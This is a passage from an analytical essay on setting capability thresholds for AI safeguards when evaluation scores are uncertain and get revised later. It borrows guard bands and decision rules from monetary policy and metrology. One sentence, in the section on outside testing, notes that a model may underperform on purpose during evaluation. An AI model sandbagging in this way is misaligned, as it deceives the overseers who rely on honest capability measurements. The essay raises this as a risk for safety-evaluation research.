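Economists have another argument for caution, which William Brainard published in 1967. As Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, explains, Brainard's central bank can see the disturbance it wants to offset but doesn't know exactly how strongly its policy works. If a unit of policy has an average effect of $k$, with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the best response to a disturbance $x$ is

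$$r = \frac{x}{k + \sigma_k^2/k}$$

With $k = 1$ and a variance of 0.5, the bank should offset two-thirds of the disturbance. A stronger response would make the outcome more variable, because it multiplies an unknown effect.

A developer is also unsure how well its safeguards work, but this isn't a good reason to use fewer of them. An interest-rate cut that works better than expected can cause inflation, whereas a filter that blocks more weapons advice than expected creates nothing that needs to be offset. The filter's main drawback is that it refuses some legitimate requests.

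Even in monetary policy, uncertainty can favour a stronger response. In one of Barlevy's examples, a central bank doesn't know how long shocks last. Suppose either 50% or 90% of each shock carries over to the next period, and the bank responds as if the figure were 70%. Its error is 20 percentage points either way, but longer-lasting shocks build up, so the loss is about four times as large if the true figure is 90%. To limit its worst possible loss, the bank would respond more strongly, as if the figure were about 77%. Barlevy concludes that asymmetries like this one determine whether a bank should do more or less under uncertainty.

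Research from the Banque de France casts doubt on how much caution achieves. In its model, a central bank can move slowly at first but must eventually set the same interest rate it would have set if it had ignored uncertainty.

### The case for acting sooner

The precautionary argument has different premises:

1. The developer either adds a set of safeguards or doesn't.
2. A missed trigger costs $M$ and a false trigger costs $F$, and $M$ is much larger.
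3. Given all the evidence, there is a probability $p$ that the model is above the capability threshold.

Adding the safeguards has the lower expected cost when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed trigger is 19 times as bad as a false one, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 5%, rather than the 50% that would apply if the two were equally bad.

Attenuation and precaution seem to conflict because attenuation assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad, while precaution assumes that one is far worse. A developer can use both by applying attenuation when working out what to believe, and then considering how bad each error would be when deciding how to act.

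In an invented example, the capability threshold is 60 and the developer expects its new model's true ability to be about 40, with a standard deviation of 10. The test's errors also have a standard deviation of 10, and the model scores 58. The best estimate of its ability is halfway between 40 and 58, or 49. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 7 points, which leaves a 6% chance that true ability is above 60. Under the 5% rule, the developer should add the safeguards even though the model's true ability is probably well below its score.

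Whether precaution means acting sooner when the test is noisier depends on what the developer expected before the test. The table shows the score at which the same 5% rule requires safeguards.

| Standard deviation of test errors | Developer expected 40 | Developer expected 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 53 |
| 10 | 57 | 47 |
| 20 | 66 | 26 |

A developer that expected 40 starts with a 2% chance that the model is above 60, and a high score from a very poor test should raise that chance only slightly. A developer that expected 50 starts with a 16% chance, so it needs good evidence to justify leaving the safeguards off, which is a rule-out standard. Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to the position of the developer that expected 50 when they first applied such a standard, because their earlier models had already come near the threshold.

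### Where the probability comes from

Applying the precautionary rule requires a probability, but most tests produce a score. Kasirzadeh argues that developers should connect test results to risk through an explicit statistical model, called a measurement model. Anthropic's original safety levels, for example, amount to a ranking of catastrophic risk based on test results, expert attempts to break the AI model and the conditions of its release. A measurement model would make it possible to check whether different evaluators put the same AI model at the same level. Kasirzadeh suggests that, until tests improve, developers use a larger safety buffer for the higher levels and release models in stages, with new evidence of safety required at each stage.

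*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for setting quantitative thresholds that account for uncertainty. These networks combine linked probabilities about attackers, targets and the model's abilities into an estimate of risk, and the paper illustrates the method with phishing. Developers could update such a network when a capability score changes, without relying on the new score alone. The estimate would still depend on the probabilities people put into it, which may be little better than guesses for rare catastrophes.

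A decision-maker who can't assign probabilities could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Barlevy points out that this choice depends on which scenarios are considered, and that adding or removing one can reverse it. In a version of Brainard's problem, a central bank should respond actively if it is certain that its policy pushes in the right direction, but should do nothing if there is any possibility that the policy pushes the other way. A developer that considered every imaginable catastrophe would probably never release a model, so a framework based on worst cases has to specify which scenarios to include.

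### Hard lines and graded steps

When a capability score is close to a single threshold, a small measurement error can switch the whole safeguard requirement on or off. Graded steps, like those of the bank capital buffer, reduce this sensitivity. If a developer phased in its safeguards evenly between scores of 50 and 70, a 6-point error within that range would change 30% of the requirement.

Some safeguards are easier to apply partially than others. A developer can limit how many people use a model, which tools it can access or how quickly a release expands. But a partial security programme may leave the model's weights almost as easy to steal as before.

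Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the economic literature directly by adapting six parts of the Basel III banking rules to models that AI companies use internally. Safeguards would rise with a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

$$\text{ECAR} = \text{training compute} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{reach}$$

Mehta accepts that this is an estimate and gives confidence intervals for its factors. But multiplying the factors can magnify their errors. If three factors are each 20% too high, their product is 73% too high.

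Autonomy and reach scores are also relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. If every company's models became more autonomous together, the leading model would still score 1 for autonomy, and ECAR would miss the shared increase. The credit gap has a similar weakness, because a long boom gradually raises the trend that credit is compared with.

Mehta also proposes a Capability Surge Index as a counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap. It would track how fast ECAR was rising across the most important companies, along with dangerous-capability results and progress on standard tests. Safeguards would tighten when progress accelerated and relax when it slowed, though a public coordinator would make the final decision. ECAR would still set the basic requirement, which matters because slower progress doesn't make existing models less capable. A dangerous-capability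 result above a preset level could tighten controls immediately, so the design combines graded steps, adjustments for the pace of progress and a fixed threshold.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

An AI developer could adapt the difference rule by comparing a new model with one it has already judged safe, and adding safeguards if the improvement exceeds a set amount. Any error that affects both scores equally cancels out. If each score's error has standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation $c$, then

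$$\text{standard deviation of the error in the difference} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

If the errors in two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference between the scores is less than half as large as the error in a single score. At a correlation of 0.5 the two are the same size, and if the errors are unrelated, the error in the difference is 41% larger.

Comparing the old and new figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how well this would have worked. The last column below shows how much the revision changed the ratio between two models' horizons.

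| New model | Compared with | Change in new model's horizon | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +18% | +10% |
| GPT-5 | o3 | +55% | +20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | +11% | −6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | +11% | −29% |
| GPT-5 | November 2023 version of GPT-4 | +55% | +266% |

In the three comparisons with a recent model from the same developer, the ratio changed by about half as much as the new model's horizon did, or less. The comparison with a competitor's model made the revision larger. GPT-4's horizon fell while GPT-5's rose, so the ratio between them went from 16 to 59. In that case, a difference trigger would have been far less stable than a simple threshold.

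Some errors mainly affect the newest model. AISI's token limit lowered the scores of newer models most, so a comparison under that limit would have understated the improvement from older to newer models.

Small permitted steps can also add up. If a developer released a model every six weeks, the time horizon would rise by about 25% per release at the growth rate METR measured for models since 2023. A trigger set at a 30% rise per release would never fire, although the horizon would grow almost sevenfold in a year. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that measuring added risk against a shifting baseline, such as the company's own previous model, may allow a "boiling frog" rise in total risk. Jackson and colleagues likewise object that comparisons with earlier AI can make intolerable risk seem normal.

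Competitors' models are also an unsafe baseline for judging risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if companies take account of the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

A developer could prevent this drift by always comparing new models with the same old one, but the GPT-4 example suggests that fewer errors cancel as the two models become less similar. A recent baseline gives a more accurate comparison and a fixed one limits the total increase, so a trigger based on the difference between models probably needs both.

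The economists' difference rule also depends on a regular measure of outcomes, which AI developers lack. The rule responds to inflation, which shows within months or years whether policy has been too loose. When Orphanides and Williams looked for a difference rule that worked across three models of the economy, the best one responded to inflation nearly four times as strongly as the rule tuned for their baseline model. Security incidents provide some information about AI, but a developer can't wait for a series of biological attacks to learn that its threshold was too high.

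### Where the analogy breaks down

The output gap rises and falls, but the capability of leading models mostly rises. A trigger that misses one model will therefore often catch its successor, as a two-hour line would have caught GPT-5 after missing o3. This makes it possible to express a measurement error as a delay:

$$\text{delay} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{final estimate}}{\text{real-time estimate}}\right)$$

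At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the revision to o3's measurement equals about 48 days of progress. A false trigger is often less harmful because the developer has only added safeguards before it needs them, and this strengthens the case for precaution.

A developer that misses a trigger and publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, whereas a central bank can reverse an interest-rate cut at its next meeting. $M$ is therefore much larger for publishing the weights than for a restricted release, so the same test result can justify the restricted release and rule out publication.

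The organisation that measures a model may also gain from a low score. The attenuation formula assumes that errors average zero, but a developer that consistently puts too little effort into testing will get scores that are too low, and repeating the tests will not remove that bias. Kasirzadeh warns that companies could also argue for a more lenient definition of catastrophe to put a model in a lower risk class, and suggests tying financial obligations to the accuracy of a developer's risk classifications.

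Outside testing helps only if the testers have enough access. Mehta would give less credit for testing when the testers are less independent or have limited access. Under the provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model counts in full, while an hour through an ordinary public interface counts as 12 minutes. The model may also underperform on purpose, which is a problem economists don't face when they measure GDP.

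AI developers have few past revisions from which to estimate their typical error. Even if the seven revisions METR listed were independent, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate. They are less informative than that because they share the same change of tasks. Orphanides and Williams found that underestimating measurement error does more harm than overestimating it, so developers have good reason to assume a figure near the top of that range.

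Many models may never get a final estimate. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its first version, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Economists can still recalculate the output gap for 1975, but nobody can retest a deleted model. Developers could avoid some of this loss by keeping retired models and full records of their tests.

Bank regulators can check whether the first estimate of the credit gap predicted later crises, even if economists never agree on a final figure. AI developers have too few past catastrophes to make the same check, and their safeguards are meant to prevent the events that would provide the data.

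## A trigger designed for a score that will be revised: a worked example

Suppose a developer decides that its models need stronger safeguards once they can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It measures this with the 50% time horizon, so the capability threshold, T, is 480 minutes. It also expects later testing to revise every score it acts on. The trigger below is hypothetical, and its costs are invented.

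### Choosing the probability

Under the precautionary rule, the developer should add the safeguards when the probability that the true level exceeds T is at least

$$q = \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

where $C_f$ is the cost of a false trigger and $C_m$ the cost of a missed one. Attenuation affects only the estimate of the probability.

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies the same rule to approving a production process, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to releasing AI models. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should block any model with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe.

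The harm from each kind of error is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the right decision. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) sets this out for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed chance of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the threshold for treating a reading as positive falls from a 38% probability of atrial fibrillation to 22%.

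The subtraction matters for AI because safeguards prevent only part of the harm. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent 60% of that harm but impose a loss of 10 units whether or not the model is dangerous. Adding them to a dangerous model leaves a total loss of 50 units, so a missed trigger adds another 50. The developer should therefore add safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%. Counting the full 100 units as the loss from a miss would put the threshold at 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%. A developer with weaker safeguards should wait for a higher probability before adding them, but it can also hold the model back, which may be better than releasing it with or without safeguards.

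### From a probability to a score

Errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the horizon, so logarithms are easier to work with than minutes:

$$\ln(\text{final estimate}) = \ln(\text{score}) + b + \text{error}$$

Here $b$ is the expected upward revision and the error follows a normal curve with standard deviation $s$. Assume for now a flat prior, which means that before the test the developer considers every level equally likely on the logarithmic scale. The probability that the final estimate exceeds T is then

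$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(\text{score}) + b - \ln T}{s}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a value. Setting this equal to q and solving for the score gives the line at which the developer must act:

$$\text{score} \geq T\,e^{-b - zs}$$

The number $z$ is the point on a standard normal curve that leaves probability q above it.

If METR's usual margin of a factor of two in both directions is a 95% range, $s$ is $\ln 2/1.96$, or 0.354. With $b = 0$, the lines are:

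| Cost of a missed trigger relative to a false one | q | z | Act at a score of | Days early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | 480 minutes | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 1.28 | 305 minutes | 86 |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 268 minutes | 110 |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 211 minutes | 155 |

The last column converts the ratio of 480 to the score into time, using METR's doubling time of 131 days. At 9 to 1, the guard band is 175 minutes wide. If a developer releases a model every three months and its models' time horizons grow at METR's rate, the band makes it add the safeguards about one release earlier.

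If the developer expects scores to be revised upward by 20%, it divides every line by 1.2. The equal-cost line falls to 400 minutes, the 9-to-1 line to 254 and the 99-to-1 line to 176, and the developer acts 34 days earlier in each case. A revision of this size is realistic, since the scores of the five listed models from Claude Sonnet 3.7 onwards rose by an average of 23% when METR changed its tasks in January 2026.

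The expected revision can also be negative. Most of the alternative statistical methods that METR tried lowered the estimated horizons of recent models. If the developer expects a 20% fall, the 9-to-1 line rises to 381 minutes and the equal-cost line to 600, which is above T.

### When the developer already knows something

A flat prior is reasonable when the test is much more precise than anything the developer knew beforehand. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from an intergovernmental organisation for measurement in law and trade, gives the formula for other cases. The formula averages the prediction and the measurement, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

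Suppose the developer predicted a horizon of 240 minutes from its earlier models, with a 95% range of a factor of four either way. The prediction gets a fifth of the weight and the test result gets the rest. At 9 to 1, the line rises from 305 minutes to 344. If the developer had predicted 480 minutes with the same uncertainty, the line would instead fall to 289. A regulator might still prefer the flat prior, because a developer that chooses its own prediction can raise the line by predicting a low horizon.

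### Guard bands in measurement standards

Factories and laboratories have used guard bands for decades. OIML explains that without one, a measurement very close to the limit has about a 50% chance of leading to the wrong decision. UKAS, which accredits British laboratories, argues in its guidance *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that simply comparing a reading with the limit cannot define a valid decision rule.

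The band can go on either side of the limit. Under guarded acceptance, an inspector passes an item only if its reading is inside the limit by some margin. One international standard for manufactured parts uses a default margin of two standard deviations, so an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being faulty. The same margin would put the AI trigger at 237 minutes, which amounts to treating a missed trigger as 43 times as bad as a false one.

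Guarded rejection puts the band on the other side of the limit and is used when people want clear evidence before they penalise someone. In OIML's example, police with a radar accurate to 2% issue a ticket in a 100 km/h zone only at a reading of 107 or more, so they are at least 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. An AI developer that waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards is using guarded rejection.

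Proposals for AI already include similar rules. Anterola and colleagues suggest a biological-weapons trigger that would fire if, at the 90th percentile of simulated results, a model doubled an attacker's chance of success. This corresponds to q = 10%, or a cost ratio of 9 to 1. They caution that nobody yet has the expert estimates needed to run it.

The closer a score is to the line, the more precise the test must be. In Anthropic's expert trials, the measured uplift was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, against a line of 2, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. At 9 to 1, a developer could treat 1.82 as below the line only if the 95% range was within about 15% either way. For 1.97, the range would have to be within about 2%, which is far more precise than a small human trial can be.

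A developer should also avoid building in the same caution twice. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends reading a model's capability at a preset success rate, such as 10%. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 53 minutes completes 10% of eight-hour tasks. Adding the 9-to-1 guard band would then lower the trigger to 34 minutes. Either choice might be sensible alone, but together they make the trigger far stricter than the stated costs justify.

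### Other design features

A revised score can still reverse a decision made with a guard band. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes under version 1.0 of METR's test and 320 under version 1.1, so it would have moved from below the 305-minute line to above it. Other features of the trigger can reduce the damage from errors like this.

| Feature | Error it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graded safeguards | A small error that switches every safeguard on or off | More lines to set and defend; some safeguards do little when only partly in place |
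| Provisional activation with a dated re-test | False triggers that nobody corrects | A second round of testing, with the safeguards in place meanwhile |
| Safeguards that are harder to switch off than on | Low scores that occur by chance | False triggers last longer |
| Re-scoring old models with every new test version | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in ability | Computing time, and keeping retired models available |
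| A public log of revisions | Wrong values for b and s | Staff time, embarrassment, and the need to withhold details that could help attackers |
| Several tests with unrelated errors | Flaws specific to one test | Building and running more tests |
| Safeguards on by default | Missed triggers, including those from errors nobody expected | Harmless models carry the safeguards too |

**Graded safeguards.** A developer can set a separate trigger for each safeguard by comparing the harm of applying it too late with the harm of applying it too early. Nobody can recall published weights, so the ratio for withholding them might be 99 to 1, which puts the trigger at 211 minutes. Filters on a public service might have a ratio of 9 to 1 and start at 305 minutes. Limiting the model to vetted customers shuts out many legitimate users, so the developer might wait until 480 minutes.

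Anterola and colleagues propose a series of increasing thresholds for hacking ability, from multi-step attacks to independent break-ins against hardened targets. A model reaches the lowest threshold when it completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a preset number of attempts. Testers first reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and later reported 6 of 10. The revision would not have changed the decision, because both results are well above zero.

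The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter. But a single success meets that condition, so one run can still decide it. The rule can also miss a weaker model, since one that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten.

Suppose the developer adds safeguards at a score of 305 minutes, where there is a 10% chance that the model is above T, but removes them only when that chance falls below 5%. On the same test, removal requires a score below 268 minutes, so a model that first scores 320 and then 289 keeps its safeguards. If the developer repeats the test with enough new tasks to narrow the range to a factor of 1.5, the cutoff for removing them rises to 342 minutes. A score of 320 on the better test would be low enough to remove the safeguards, so the developer has a reason to improve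 its measurement.

The rule should set a date for the re-test, such as 90 days after activation, and keep the safeguards on if nobody runs it. It should also combine all the valid results. If each re-test had an independent 10% chance of a misleadingly low score, a developer that ran five and reported only the lowest would have a 41% chance of reporting a misleadingly low score.

Measurement standards also use two stages. *Statistical methods*, a standard for checking products against requirements, allows a second stage to reduce wrong decisions. OIML describes a screening test for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory treats a reading of 2.37 or more as suspect and runs a confirmation test. The screening line is above the limit because a positive result is an accusation, but for AI safeguards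 it should be below the limit.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recommend keeping early warning signs separate from confirmed findings. They had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without a model's help. Experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. A developer could use the early ratings to activate a provisional trigger, but would still need evidence that the model was below the threshold before removing safeguards for the other three weapon types, because a study can fail to confirm a real effect.

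When a test changes, the developer has to decide whether to change T. If it chose 480 minutes because the ability to do eight hours of real work is dangerous, T stays the same, since a better test brings the score closer to the truth. If it chose 480 because a particular model with that score seemed dangerous, T has to move to that model's score on the new version. An average rise of 23% would put T at about 590 minutes. The developer should then leave the 23% out of $b$ to avoid correcting for the same change twice.

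A developer can estimate $b$ and $s$ from a log of revisions. With 30 independent revisions, the true standard deviation would probably be between 0.8 and 1.3 times the estimate, a much narrower range than METR's seven revisions allow. Kaur proposes a reporting template that would make such a log more useful. For each result, the developer would publish the number of independent trials, how strongly they are correlated, and the decision rule it chose beforehand.

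**Several tests.** The developer can express each score as a distance from that test's own line and average the results. If $k$ tests have equally large errors with correlation $c$, the standard deviation of the average error is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

Using three tests with unrelated errors raises the 9-to-1 line from 305 minutes to 370. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the line rises only to 332. Running three tests with the same inadequate token budget would not remove the error they share. The same problem occurs within a test. In one of Kaur's examples, 1,000 questions come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide about as much information as 290 independent questions.

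**Keeping safeguards on by default** is the AI version of the positive neutral buffer for banks. It makes most sense for safeguards that impose little burden, because a small $C_f$ puts the threshold so low that nearly every leading model would cross it anyway. The developer can then save its careful measurement for the more burdensome safeguards.

### Objections to guard bands

The guard band may well trigger safeguards for all of the most capable models, but those models would soon pass 480 minutes anyway. At 9 to 1, the band brings the trigger date forward by about three months. It can still distinguish smaller models that do not need the safeguards.

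The objection is stronger when measurement is poor. With a 95% range of a factor of three, the 9-to-1 line falls to 234 minutes and the 99-to-1 line to 130. A developer with a range that wide effectively has safeguards on by default, and it should say so. Improving the test narrows the band. Reducing the range from a factor of two to a factor of 1.5 raises the 9-to-1 line to 368 minutes and avoids 36 days of safeguards. In one of OIML's examples, a fivefold improvement in accuracy cuts the share of good items wrongly rejected from 1.5% to 0.07%, and also lets fewer bad items pass.

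The cost ratios are guesses, and developers rarely publish any. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. But a developer that leaves out the ratio still chooses one through its trigger. If it has a flat prior, expects no revision, and acts at exactly 480 minutes, it is treating the two errors as equally bad. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even under uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one.

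The result is also fairly insensitive to the ratio. Raising it from 9:1 to 99:1 makes a missed trigger 11 times as bad relative to a false one, but the developer acts only 70 days earlier. People who disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore disagree by only a couple of months about when to act.

Very high ratios have a different problem because they depend on the far end of the error curve. A developer that estimates $s$ from only seven revisions should use a curve with thicker tails, as OIML does for the nandrolone test. At the same $s$, this lowers the 9-to-1 line only from 305 minutes to 288, but the 99-to-1 line from 211 to 158.

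The formula doesn't cover some errors. When AISI gave one model a larger token budget, its time horizon rose sixfold. With $s$ at 0.354, the formula puts the chance of a revision that large at less than one in a million. The trigger has to specify a token budget close to what a real attacker could afford, and the developer has to estimate separately how much a larger budget would add to the time horizon.

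**Developers can argue over s.** For example, the five recent revisions in METR's January update have a standard deviation of only about 0.15, and using that value for s would raise the 9-to-1 line to 397 minutes. 0.15 is too small because the two versions share most of their tasks, but a developer could defend it because it comes from real revisions.

Arguing over $b$ would work even better. A developer could cite METR's very uncertain correction for errors in task lengths as a reason to expect every score to fall by 36%, as Claude Opus 4.6's did. That would move the 9-to-1 line from 305 minutes to 477 and remove almost all of the guard band.

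The best protection is to have someone other than the developer set both numbers before anyone tests the model. Kaur recommends publishing decision criteria in advance and having independent evaluators judge whether a test can support the claim based on it. Changes to $b$ and $s$ could then apply only to later models. Since underestimating measurement error usually does more harm than overestimating it, the rule could start with a wide range and let developers narrow it with evidence from the log.

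**Frequent false triggers will erode support.** If scores are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across the 9-to-1 guard band, about 73% of the triggers inside it will be false. For a 99-to-1 band, the share is 83%. Manufacturers accept similar figures. In OIML's example of a resistor factory, inspection cuts the share of shipped resistors that are faulty from 10% to 1%, but 44% of the rejected resistors are good.

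*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) finds that a higher cost ratio adds the most false rejections among processes that barely qualify. The equivalent for an AI trigger is a model just below the threshold, whose successor will probably need the safeguards anyway. That makes a false trigger easier to defend, though users who lose legitimate answers may not be persuaded. A developer can help by announcing the expected share of false triggers in advance, and by explaining that each activation means it couldn't rule out danger.

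Support will be harder to keep if crossing the threshold brings a penalty or implies wrongdoing. A regulator that wanted to fine developers for missed triggers would have good reason to use guarded rejection, as the police do for speeding. To be 99.9% sure that a model was above 480 minutes (8 hours), the regulator would need a score of about 24 hours, beyond the 16 hours at which METR called its measurements unreliable. It would do better to fine developers for skipping a re-test or hiding a revision, because it can establish either without knowing the model's true ability.
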